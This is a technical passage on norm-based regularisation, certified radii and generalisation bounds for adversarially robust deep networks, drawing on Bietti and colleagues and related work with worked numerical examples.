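‖f‖_δ = sup over x and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1 of f(x + δ) − f(x) ≤ ‖f‖_H.

The maximum covers every possible input x, not only the training data. If perturbations can have length up to ε, the maximum is a lower bound on ε‖f‖_H, so ε also sets the strength of the penalty.

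A second subset contains the difference between any two feature vectors, divided by the distance between the two inputs. Its inner products with f are slopes, and it leads to the gradient penalty:

‖∇f‖ = sup over x of ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖f‖_H.

Over the whole input space, both penalties equal the Lipschitz constant L. The networks that Bietti and colleagues study have no bias terms, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Scaling any pair of inputs until they are a distance of 1 apart therefore leaves the slope between them unchanged. Even a perfect search would not remove the gap between L and ‖f‖_H.

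In practice, the search covers only the current minibatch, the small random group of examples that each training step uses. One step with the perturbation penalty runs as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on the minibatch.
2. For each input x, use five steps of projected gradient ascent to look for the δ that raises f(x + δ) − f(x) the most.
3. Keep only the input and perturbation with the largest rise.
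4. Hold both fixed and differentiate the squared rise with respect to the weights. Add the result, multiplied by the penalty strength, to the gradient of the loss, and update the weights.

The gradient penalty needs no search for δ. The training step computes ∇f(x) for each input, picks the longest gradient, and differentiates its squared length with respect to the weights. This requires differentiating the network twice, and Luo and colleagues note this extra computation for gradient penalties in general. With several classes, both methods find a separate maximum for each class score and add the squares of these maxima.

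Replacing the whole input space with a minibatch weakens the bound further. In the small network, the input (−2, −2) has a zero gradient, and no perturbation of length 1 changes the output. A minibatch of such points would make both penalties zero, although L is 4.24. At (0.01, −0.01), the gradient has length 3, but a perturbation of length 1 can raise the output by as much as 4.21 by crossing into the region where both inputs are positive. The two penalties can therefore differ on the same data, although they are equal in theory.

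The choice between a maximum and an average also matters, because an average can stay small even when the network's slope is very steep at a few inputs. For example, Luo and colleagues describe a penalty for generative adversarial networks (image generators that train against a second network, the critic). It averages (‖∇D(x)‖₂ − 1)² over the data, where D is the critic.

These derivations all depend on the ℓ2 norm, because the feature map is non-expansive in that norm. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the corresponding gradient penalty uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Bietti and colleagues offer this version as a heuristic, with no bound on the RKHS norm to justify it.

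### Penalties from shifts and warps

The feature map also limits the effect of deformations, which supplies another subset of vectors. If a family of small shifts and warps never moves an image's features by more than r, then

‖f‖_τ = sup over x and τ of |f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ r‖f‖_H,

where x_τ is the image x after the deformation τ. The stability theorem of Bietti and Mairal supplies a value of r, provided that the images have bounded length.

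Bietti and colleagues tested this penalty on a collection of handwritten digits that can generate endless deformed copies. At each training step, they drew 32 random deformations of every digit in the minibatch. For each class score, they penalised the largest change over all digits and deformations. This search does not follow a gradient, so it can easily miss the worst deformation. They also used average pooling to match the assumptions of the stability theorem more closely.

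For very small deformations, a derivative can replace the search. A slight warp of size α changes an image x by approximately αt_x, where the tangent vector t_x gives each pixel's initial rate of change. The output changes by about α⟨∇f(x), t_x⟩. Penalising the slope ⟨∇f(x), t_x⟩ in 30 random tangent directions per digit gives a version of tangent propagation, a method from the 1990s. This penalty flattens the function only in the directions in which deformations move the image, while the ordinary gradient penalty flattens it in all directions.

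Training can combine the perturbation and deformation penalties, because each covers directions that the other misses. The larger of ‖f‖_δ and ‖f‖_τ / r is a better lower bound on the norm than either alone. Bietti and colleagues add the two squared penalties instead of taking the larger.

### Upper bounds from the weights

Bietti and Mairal's upper bound rises with the norm of every layer, so training can lower it by shrinking the layers' spectral norms, without evaluating the full formula.

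Such a bound can be loose. In the small network, the spectral norms of W₁ and W₂ are 3 and √10 ≈ 3.16, and their product, 9.49, is more than twice the true Lipschitz constant of 4.24. The first layer stretches x₁ the most, but the second layer responds most strongly to the unit that carries x₂, so no input gets the maximum stretch from both.

The product also depends on how the weights represent the function. ReLU(3x₁) equals 3 · ReLU(x₁), so the factor of 3 can move from the first layer to the second. The layers become W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = (3, 3). They compute the same function, but the product falls to 4.24.

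Misalignment between layers can matter more as a network gets deeper. Luo and colleagues report an estimate for wide layers whose most-stretched directions are independent and random. In that case, the product of the layers' norms overstates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or nearly 30,000 for ten layers. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the overestimate can grow.

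**Penalising the spectral norms.** Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add the squared spectral norms of all layers to the loss:

loss + (λ/2) Σ σ(Wₖ)².

Their aim was better accuracy on unseen data, whereas Bietti and colleagues use the penalty to lower the upper bound on the RKHS norm. If the squared norms of N layers sum to S, the product of the norms is at most (S/N)^(N/2), so limiting the sum also limits the product. But the sum does not always distinguish a loose bound from a tight one. Both versions of the small network have S = 19, although their products are 9.49 and 4.24.

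The gradient of σ(W)²/2 is σuvᵀ, where v is the direction that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. A gradient descent step on this penalty shrinks W only along v. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, shrinks W in every direction. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can therefore lose useful information about the input.

Computing u and v exactly at every step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato use power iteration, which starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ. Each round enlarges the most-stretched component more than the others. For W₁ = diag(3, 1) and a start at (1, 1), the successive estimates of the spectral norm are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Because the weights change little between training steps, Yoshida and Miyato keep v from the previous step and run one round per step.

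**Limiting the spectral norms.** A penalty trades the size of the norms against the loss, but a projection enforces a fixed limit. After each weight update, Bietti and colleagues compute the singular values of every layer and cut any that exceed the limit down to it. When they imposed the final limit τ from the start, training hardly reduced the loss. They therefore tighten it gradually:

τₜ = τ(1 + e^(−t/κ)).

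The limit starts at 2τ and falls towards τ, at a speed that κ controls. κ was 2 epochs (passes through the training data) when the aim was accuracy on small datasets, and 50 epochs when it was robustness.

A cheaper option is to rescale the whole matrix whenever its norm exceeds a limit β. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) combines this rule with adversarial training:

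W ← W / max(1, σ(W)/β).

With a limit of 2 on the singular values, clipping them turns diag(3, 1) into diag(2, 1), while rescaling the whole matrix gives diag(2, 0.67). Rescaling also shrinks the second singular value, which was already within the limit.

### What the layer norms leave out

Two shortcuts in these algorithms matter little for regularisation but can invalidate a certificate. The first is in convolutional layers, where both Yoshida and Miyato and Bietti and colleagues arrange the filters in a matrix with one row per output channel and compute its spectral norm. This norm measures how much the layer can stretch a single patch, not a whole image.

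With 3 by 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, each pixel appears in up to nine patches, so the layer can stretch an image by up to √9 = 3 times the norm of the filter matrix. For example, an averaging filter with nine weights of 1/9 has a filter matrix of norm 1/3, but the layer's true norm is about 1 because it leaves a uniform image unchanged away from the borders.

The discrepancy multiplies with depth. If eight such layers each have a filter norm of 0.8, the product of the filter norms is 0.17, while the bound from this argument is (3 × 0.8)⁸, or about 1,100. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use the bound unless someone computes the norms of the full convolutions.

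The second shortcut is power iteration, which measures how much W stretches one vector. That stretch can never exceed the spectral norm, so the estimates approach the norm from below, and a product of unfinished estimates may not be an upper bound. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, then takes the Frobenius norm and, after t replacements, its 2ᵗ-th root. For diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, the estimates after zero, one and two replacements are 3.16, 3.01 and 3.0001. Because the estimates stay above the norm, stopping early still gives a valid bound. The method is also differentiable, so training can use the bound as a penalty.

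### How the perturbation penalty differs from adversarial training

The perturbation penalty and PGD adversarial training both search for harmful changes by gradient ascent, but they maximise different quantities.

| | Perturbation penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity maximised | rise in the output | loss |
| Labels needed | no | yes |
| Inputs in principle | the whole input space | the training examples |
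| Inputs in one step | the worst in the minibatch | every one in the minibatch |
| Role in training | added to the ordinary loss | replaces the ordinary loss |

The penalty does not depend on labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. It also penalises steep slopes that do no harm. If a two-class network correctly gives an image a positive score, a perturbation that raises the score further only strengthens the prediction, but the penalty still includes that increase.

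Adversarial training is also connected to the RKHS norm. For the hinge and logistic losses, the loss never changes by more than the output does. A perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε changes the output by at most ε‖f‖_H, so

average worst-case loss ≤ average loss + ε‖f‖_H.

Adversarial training minimises the left side, which is a lower bound on a norm-penalised objective. Reducing it does not necessarily reduce the right side.

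### When robust training equals a norm penalty

For one older kind of classifier, the two sides are equal. A support vector machine (SVM) predicts with the sign of w·x + b and trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that

max over perturbations of Σ hinge loss = Σ hinge loss + c‖w‖,

for every w and b, under two conditions. No linear classifier may separate the training data perfectly, and the attacker must share a single budget c among all the training points, so that Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

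The proof bounds the attacker's gain from above and below. Moving a point by δᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so an attacker with total budget c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Because the data are not separable, at least one point is misclassified, and its hinge loss rises linearly as its margin falls. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by exactly c‖w‖ by using the whole budget on that point.

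Standard adversarial training violates the second condition because it gives each point its own budget. Suppose three points have margins of −0.5, 0.5 and 3, and w has length 2. Their hinge losses are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 2. A shared budget of 0.5 can lower one margin by 1, which raises the total to 3, as the equation predicts. With a budget of 0.5 for each point, the total rises to 4. The first two losses each increase by 1, but the third point still has a margin of 2, so its loss stays at zero. A norm penalty with three times the coefficient would give 5.

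Xu and colleagues extend the result to kernel SVMs, with the RKHS norm replacing ‖w‖. The attacker then perturbs the feature vectors directly and can reach points in feature space that correspond to no input. The result also requires the data to be non-separable in feature space. With some common kernels, including the Gaussian, this condition fails, and the norm penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage the attacker can do.

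Deep networks often fit their training data perfectly, so the exact result seldom applies to them, but it does explain why adversarial training acts like a norm penalty on some examples and not on others. If the margin is large enough, a perturbation that lowers it leaves the hinge loss unchanged. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), still rises, but its slope has size 1/(1 + e^margin), which shrinks quickly as the margin grows. The table shows how much each loss rises when a perturbation lowers the margin by 1.

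| Margin before the perturbation | Rise in hinge loss | Rise in logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.011 |

Adversarial training penalises steep slopes in the network's output at nearly full strength on badly misclassified points, where the logistic loss rises almost as much as the output changes. This penalty almost disappears on well-classified points, where the loss is nearly flat. A gradient penalty on the loss weakens in the same way, because the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the slope of the loss. The penalties ‖f‖_δ and ‖∇f‖ depend only on the output, so they do not weaken.

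Bietti and colleagues see a possible advantage in this fading, since regularisation relaxes automatically when the data are easy to separate. But a network can also lower its adversarial loss by raising its margins instead of reducing its slopes. Suppose the margin at a training point is 5 and the worst perturbation lowers it to 4. Multiplying the function by ten changes these to 50 and 40. The worst-case loss falls from 0.018 to almost zero, while the RKHS norm grows tenfold. Rescaling leaves the certified radius unchanged, but a network may also become steeper away from the training points to fit them better, and adversarial training does not prevent that.

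### Only an upper bound can certify

A certificate needs a number at least as large as the function's steepest slope. An upper bound on ‖f‖_H is such a number, but a lower bound is not, because a small one may mean either that the function is flat or that the search missed the steep parts.

The small network gives an example of a false certificate. Subtracting 1 from its output turns it into a two-class classifier, which gives the input (0.01, −0.01) a score of −0.97. The nearest input with a positive score is just over 0.236 away.

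| Number used as the slope | Value | Radius it gives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.49 | 0.102 | proved |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 4.24 | 0.229 | proved |
| Largest rise found from this input | 4.21 | 0.230 | true, but not proved |
| Gradient at this input | 3 | 0.323 | false |

The third radius happens to be correct, but the search for perturbations does not show this. CLEVER has the same problem. It samples gradients near an input and extrapolates to the largest one. Luo and colleagues note that its estimates are often tight but provide no formal certificate. Methods that prove tighter bounds than the product, such as semidefinite or integer programming, need much more computation.

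Training a network with a lower-bound penalty does not change this, even if the network then resists every attack that researchers try.

A lower bound can still show that a norm-based certificate will be weak. If a search finds a slope of 50, then ‖f‖_H is at least 50, so a tighter upper bound cannot raise the certified radius |f(x)| / ‖f‖_H above |f(x)| / 50. Together, the two bounds show how much a better estimate of the norm could increase the certified radius.

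Bietti and colleagues also combine the two kinds of control during training. Each step updates the weights using the gradient of either the loss plus a lower-bound penalty or the adversarial loss. It then clips each layer's singular values at the current limit. The penalty acts on slopes near the data. Spectral limits alone controlled these slopes too weakly to make their networks robust to attack, but they do constrain the layers across the whole input space, including regions that no minibatch reaches.

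Any certificate for the combined network must still come from the upper bound. The penalty can enlarge the certified radius only if it also leads to larger margins or smaller layer norms. If it reduces the slopes that a search can find but changes neither the margins nor the layer norms, the network may become more robust without any increase in its certified radii.

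## What can the norm guarantee about attacks on unseen data?

A certificate covers only one input, but anyone who deploys a classifier also wants to know how often it will fail on new ones. The relevant quantity is the adversarial error, which Bietti and colleagues define for two classes as

err(f, ε) = P( some δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε gives y · f(x + δ) < 0 ),

where the probability is over new examples (x, y) from the same source as the training data.

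A test set with certificates can bound the adversarial error on unseen data from above. Suppose the network and the radius are fixed before anyone looks at 10,000 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the adversarial error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the share of test images that the network misclassifies or fails to certify. Running attacks on the same images only estimates the error from below, because untried attacks may succeed on more of them.

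Learning theorists try to derive an upper bound from the training data alone, which is harder because the network has already adapted to those examples. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy under attack on its training images but 47% on test images.

### A margin bound under attack

Proposition 1 of Bietti and colleagues bounds the adversarial error with the RKHS norm. With probability at least 1 − p over the draw of n training examples, every function f in H and every γ > 0 satisfy

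err(f, ε) ≤ M( γ + 2ε‖f‖_H ) + Õ( ‖f‖_H B / (γ√n) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M(t) is the share of training examples whose margin yᵢf(xᵢ) is below t.
- ε is the attacker's ℓ2 radius, and ‖f‖_H is the RKHS norm of the trained function.
- γ is an extra margin that the user of the bound chooses. Raising it increases M but shrinks the complexity term, which is the last term in the bound.
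- B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs' feature vectors, √( (1/n) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) ).
- Õ hides constants and a term that depends logarithmically on ‖f‖_H, γ and p.

With ε = 0, this is the usual margin bound for kernel methods. The attack only raises the margin that a training example needs.

### How the proof works

The proof has four steps.

1. **Remove the attacker.** Fix a norm limit λ in advance and consider only functions with ‖f‖_H ≤ λ. A perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by at most λε, so an attack can succeed only where the margin is below λε. The adversarial error is therefore at most P( y f(x) < λε ), which involves no perturbation.
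2. **Replace the threshold with a ramp.** The ramp equals 1 for margins up to λε, then falls in a straight line to 0 at λε + γ. Its average over all possible data is at least the probability in step 1. Its average over the training set is at most M(λε + γ).
3. **Bound the gap between the two averages.** Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random signs σᵢ = ±1 on the training inputs. For functions with norm at most λ, it equals (λ/n) E‖Σ σᵢΦ(xᵢ)‖, because the best match points along the vector Σ σᵢΦ(xᵢ). The random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so this is at most λB/√n. The ramp has slope 1/γ, which gives λB/(γ√n).
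4. **Allow for every norm.** Nobody knows ‖f‖_H before training, so no single λ will do. Bietti and colleagues apply the first three steps to every power of two, for both λ and γ, and divide the failure probability p among all the pairs. For a given f, they use the smallest power of two that is at least ‖f‖_H. It is never more than 2‖f‖_H.

The factor 2 in the threshold comes from the spacing of this grid and has nothing to do with the attack. For a norm of 5, the grid value is 8, so the attack actually adds 8ε to the threshold instead of 10ε. A grid of powers of 1.1 would reduce the factor from 2 to 1.1 and slightly increase the logarithmic term. (The failure probabilities in the proof add up to about 2.9p over the whole grid, not to at most p as it states, but correcting this changes only a constant inside the logarithm.)

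### A worked example

With ‖f‖_H = 5, n = 50,000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the margin threshold is 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 2, so the first term is the share of training examples with a margin below 2.

The complexity term depends heavily on B. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of roughly 30, and the deep kernel's non-expansive feature map cannot increase that length. The table shows the term for B = 1 and B = 30. The last column uses the explicit constants in a standard theorem that Yin and colleagues quote, at 95% confidence, with λ = 5 and γ = 1 chosen in advance.

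| B | ‖f‖_H B / (γ√n) | With explicit constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.36 |

A bound of 1.36 is vacuous because no classifier's error rate can exceed 1. Most of the bound comes from doubling the 0.67 in the middle column. Reducing this doubled term to 0.1 would take about nine million training images with the same margins and norm.

### Normalised margins

As with the certified radius, rescaling f and γ together leaves the bound unchanged, apart from the logarithmic term. It therefore helps to divide every margin by the norm:

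normalised margin = yᵢf(xᵢ) / ‖f‖_H.

For a correctly classified image, the normalised margin (the margin divided by ‖f‖_H) is the certified radius from the kernel norm. With γ̄ = γ/‖f‖_H, the first term of the bound in Proposition 1 is the share of training images whose normalised margin is below γ̄ + 2ε, and the second term is of order B/(γ̄√n).

This form shows that robustness is much harder to guarantee on unseen images than on the training images. With B = 30, n = 50,000 and the constant of 2 from the standard theorem, reducing the complexity term to 0.1 requires γ̄ ≈ 2.7. To prove a low error rate against attacks of radius 0.1, nearly every training image would need a certified radius of about 2.9.

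Bietti and colleagues plot the cumulative distribution of the normalised margins. The height of the curve at a given value is the share of training examples with a smaller normalised margin. With a very large training set, γ̄ can be close to zero, so the height at 2ε is nearly the whole bound. For ε = 0.25, a height of 0.3 at 0.5 would bound the adversarial error at about 30%. With fewer examples, the best bound comes from a point further to the right, where the curve is higher but the complexity term is smaller.

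They drew these curves for CIFAR-10 networks trained with different strengths of the gradient penalty. Weak penalties gave the lower curve at small normalised margins, and strong penalties at large ones. Attacks on test images showed the same pattern, with stronger penalties helping at larger radii. This agreement suggests that the plots can help choose a penalty.

The plots guarantee nothing, however, because Bietti and colleagues divided the margins by ‖f‖_δ, a lower bound on the norm computed on 1,000 training examples, instead of by the true norm. This makes the normalised margins of correctly classified images too large. If the true norm were ten times ‖f‖_δ, the curve would have to be read at 20ε instead of 2ε. A comparison of two networks is valid only if the ratio of the true norm to ‖f‖_δ is similar for both.

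That ratio may vary widely between training methods. As Bietti and colleagues increased the radius in PGD training, ‖f‖_δ fell while the product of the layers' spectral norms rose. The two quantities stayed closer together in networks trained with the gradient and perturbation penalties, so the plots are more credible for those networks.

### Why a Lipschitz constant is not enough

The first step of the proof works with any Lipschitz constant, but the third step needs the RKHS norm, because the set of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant is far larger than the set with a given bound on the RKHS norm.

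More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, bound how many functions it takes to approximate every L-Lipschitz function with values between −1 and 1 to within η. The logarithm of that number is at most

c_d ( (1 + LD) / η )^d,

where d is the number of input coordinates, D is the diameter of the input region and c_d depends only on d. Sets of this size lead to error terms that shrink like n^(−1/d) instead of n^(−1/2). For d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the first factor is 0.996 and the second is 0.004. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, so the effective dimension is lower, but the Lipschitz constant alone cannot exploit that.

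More and colleagues also show that a smooth function can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and an L-Lipschitz function has average squared loss R on the training set. Under attacks of radius ρ, its loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at least

σ² − ( √R + Lρ )².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. The function fits every noisy label and is provably stable around each training input, but it has learned noise. The RKHS norm also limits how many different patterns the function could have fitted, a limit that a certificate at a single input does not need.

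### Bounding the worst-case loss directly

Two other groups derived adversarial bounds at about the same time as Bietti and colleagues. Both groups measured the complexity of the worst-case losses instead of raising the margin threshold.

Yin and colleagues studied linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack. If the weight vector has ℓ2 length at most W, the attack adds at most εW√(d/n) to the Rademacher complexity, and they prove that a term of this order is unavoidable. The product ε√d is the ℓ2 length of the largest allowed perturbation, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. Proposition 1 can cover ℓ∞ attacks if the radius is converted to an ℓ2 length in this way, but the threshold in the worked example would rise from 2 to about 18. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights instead removes the dependence on dimension. In experiments on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the adversarial generalisation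 error.

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, replace the attacked classifier with a new function whose ordinary loss is at least the original's worst-case loss. For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 attack, the new function is exact and lowers every margin by ε‖w‖. For a deep network, they use a "tree transform", which lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each path from the input to the output. No real attacker can do this, so the bound is valid but can be loose. It also contains a product of layer norms.

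Yin and colleagues also use a substitute loss for neural networks, and their upper bound covers only one hidden layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that such substitutes cannot bound the gap between training and test performance under the actual attack. They give the first bound on this gap for deep networks.

Each network has its own worst-case perturbations, so two similar networks must be compared at different inputs. Xiao and colleagues solve this by comparing both at the worst perturbation for whichever network has the larger worst-case loss. At that input, the ordinary losses differ by at least as much as the worst-case losses do. A fine enough grid over the weights therefore also covers all the worst-case losses.

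For a ReLU network with several classes and an ℓ2 attack, their bound on the complexity is

( 48 / (γ√n) ) · (B + ε) · √( N ln(3l) ) · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_l‖_F,

where N is the number of weights, l is the number of layers and B is now the length of the longest training image. The bound on the error rate contains twice this quantity.

For a small network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs, N is about 1.84 million. The margin on an image cannot exceed √2 · B times the product of the layer norms. The bound is useful only if at least one training image has a margin of γ or more, so γ cannot exceed that limit either. With 50,000 images, the complexity part of the error bound is then at least 610, whatever the weights are. Reducing this minimum to 1 would take about 19 billion images.

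Sharper analysis could reduce the dependence on depth and width, but it could not remove the product of norms. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for some activation and dataset, the complexity is at least of order (B + ε) times that product, divided by √n. Their experiments suggest that the bound can help explain the gap between training and test performance under attack, since the product of norms divided by the margin was larger in adversarially trained networks and correlated with that gap.

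Proposition 1 has no explicit factor for the number of weights. If every margin were as large as the norm allows, its complexity term could in principle fall to about 2/√n, or 0.009 for 50,000 images. But it is hard to prove that the norm is small enough. In the earlier three-layer example, the layer formula gave a norm bound of about 3 × 10³⁶, which would make the proposition useless for that network.

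### Are any of these bounds numerically informative?

No norm-based bound discussed here gives an informative error rate for a realistic deterministic deep network. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* found that, even without an attacker, the best Rademacher bounds of 2017 were vacuous for networks trained on real datasets.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski et al., 2024) reaches the same conclusion about earlier adversarial bounds, including those of Yin et al., Khim and Loh, and Xiao et al.

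Later norm-based bounds are tighter but still too large. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training, builds on a 2023 bound whose complexity term is of order

√( (B + ε)² l² h ln(lh) · Π‖Wⱼ‖² · Σ(‖Wⱼ‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖²) / (γ²n) ),

where h is the number of units per layer and ‖Wⱼ‖ is a spectral norm. For three layers of 512 units and 50,000 images, this is at least about 1, before the omitted constant. Even that value requires every weight matrix to have rank one and the margin to be as large as the norms allow.

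Recent work also extends the theory to other models. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) covers networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks that operate on graphs. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports bounds that track the observed errors, but for a much simpler model than a deep network.

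Another approach uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) study how the number of examples needed for robust learning depends on this dimension. Even optimal rates give little information about large networks, because their VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports that 72 units in the first hidden layer are enough to make VC bounds vacuous on MNIST.

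Mustafa and colleagues obtained the first informative adversarial bounds for neural networks by randomising the weights and the inputs. Their classifier draws its weights from a distribution Q and takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. The input noise limits how fast the vote probabilities can change, whatever the weights are, so the method does not need a small product of layer norms. An image counts as an error unless the vote is correct and certified at the chosen ℓ2 radius.

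The bound also depends on how far Q has moved from a reference distribution Q₀, called the prior. If q is the average error on the training set by this strict count, the adversarial error r satisfies

kl(q, r) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/p) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − p. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and kl is the same measure for two coins with probabilities q and r of landing heads. For example, if q is 30%, n is 50,000, p is 0.05 and KL(Q‖Q₀) is 991, the right side is 0.02 and r is at most 39.6%. The computed version adds small corrections because it estimates the votes and the average over Q by sampling.

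Mustafa and colleagues computed informative bounds for a network with about 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and one with about 41 million on CIFAR-10. The bounds were barely higher than the certified error rates measured on held-out images. These guarantees apply to the randomised classifier, not to a single network with fixed weights. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The method also needed a prior learned from data; with one chosen independently of the data, the CIFAR-10 classifier did no better than random guessing.

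## When does norm regularisation make deep networks more robust, and when does it fail?

A smaller norm does not by itself make a classifier harder to attack. If a network's last layer is linear, halving that layer's weights halves the scores, margins, gradients and RKHS norm. But the highest score still belongs to the same class at every input, so the same perturbations succeed, and every certified radius stays the same.

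In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class. Halving all the weights of such a network with 11 layers divides the product of its spectral norms by 2¹¹ = 2,048 but leaves the classifier as vulnerable as it was.

A norm penalty can still help because the training loss depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Shrinking the outputs reduces the margins, and halving a margin of 4 raises the logistic loss from 0.018 to 0.127. If the norm cannot grow, the loss can fall further only when margins grow relative to the norm, which enlarges the certified radius. This argument assumes that the penalised quantity follows the network's true slope, which the product of layer norms may not do.

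Conversely, training can reduce a penalty on the gradient of the loss by scaling the outputs up, because this gradient shrinks as margins grow. With a margin of 5 and an output gradient of length 1, multiplying the outputs by ten shrinks the gradient of the logistic loss from 0.0067 to about 2 × 10⁻²¹, again without changing robustness.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) identifies two weaknesses in defensive distillation, an older defence that divides a network's scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature shrinks the gradients but also pushes the probabilities towards equality, which removes the margin. A temperature near zero gives confident predictions but an unbounded Lipschitz constant.

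A network can have a small loss gradient at an image and still be vulnerable to attack there. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.25%. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.030 on the images where PGD failed and 3,021 on those where it succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients had stopped PGD without protecting the images from other attacks.

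### The 2019 robustness experiment

Bietti and colleagues tested their penalties on VGG-11, a plain 11-layer convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with randomly flipped and cropped images. For each method, they trained networks at several regularisation strengths and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at a fixed ℓ2 radius. These tests predate AutoAttack by a year. They then plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). The curves show which methods did better under which conditions but give few exact figures.

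- Spectral norm constraints and penalties did not produce robust networks on their own.
- Penalties on the loss gradient were preferable at low regularisation strengths. They kept clean accuracy high while improving resistance to small perturbations.
- PGD training did better at higher strengths, where the gradient no longer predicts the effect of the larger perturbations that training has to cover.
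- The ‖f‖_δ penalty, which punishes the largest rise in the output, was useful against large perturbations.
- PGD training combined with spectral projection was more robust than projection alone. Tighter spectral limits lowered clean accuracy but could improve resistance at ℓ2 radius 1.

PGD training with ℓ∞ perturbations worked better against ℓ∞ attacks than training with ℓ2 perturbations. The ‖f‖_δ and ‖∇f‖ penalties still gave some resistance to these attacks, although they control slopes in the ℓ2 norm.

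A stronger attack could change the ranking of methods whose curves lie close together. For one fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. A stronger attack could not improve the results for the spectral constraints, however, because it can only lower their accuracy under attack.

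One likely reason for their failure is that the constraint limited the norm of each layer's filter matrix instead of the larger norm of the full convolution, so the network's output could still change steeply near the data.

### Why did stronger adversarial training raise the spectral norms?

As the previous section mentioned, stronger PGD training lowered ‖f‖_δ but raised the product of the layers' spectral norms. Bietti and colleagues suggest that PGD training makes the network stable only near the training data. For example, suppose two training points on a line are 2 apart, and their outputs should be −1 and +1. A straight line between them has slope 1. If training requires the correct output everywhere within 0.8 of each point, the function must be flat in both neighbourhoods and rise by 2 in the remaining gap of 0.4, so its steepest slope is at least 5. A search within 0.8 of either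 point would miss this steep section because the function is flat there.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) provide indirect evidence for this reading in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units stay on. Roth et al. estimated the size of these regions by adding noise to inputs and counting how many units stayed in the same state. Adversarial training made the regions larger around test images but had no effect around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space, so its influence seems to be local. However, the size of a linear region does not determine its slope, so this result does not show that the network became steeper far from the data.

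The product of spectral norms could also rise while the true Lipschitz constant stays the same or falls, if the directions that successive layers stretch most become less aligned. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of a loose product. A language model with 145 million parameters, trained under limits on its weights, matched the accuracy of an unconstrained model only with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. Yet its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

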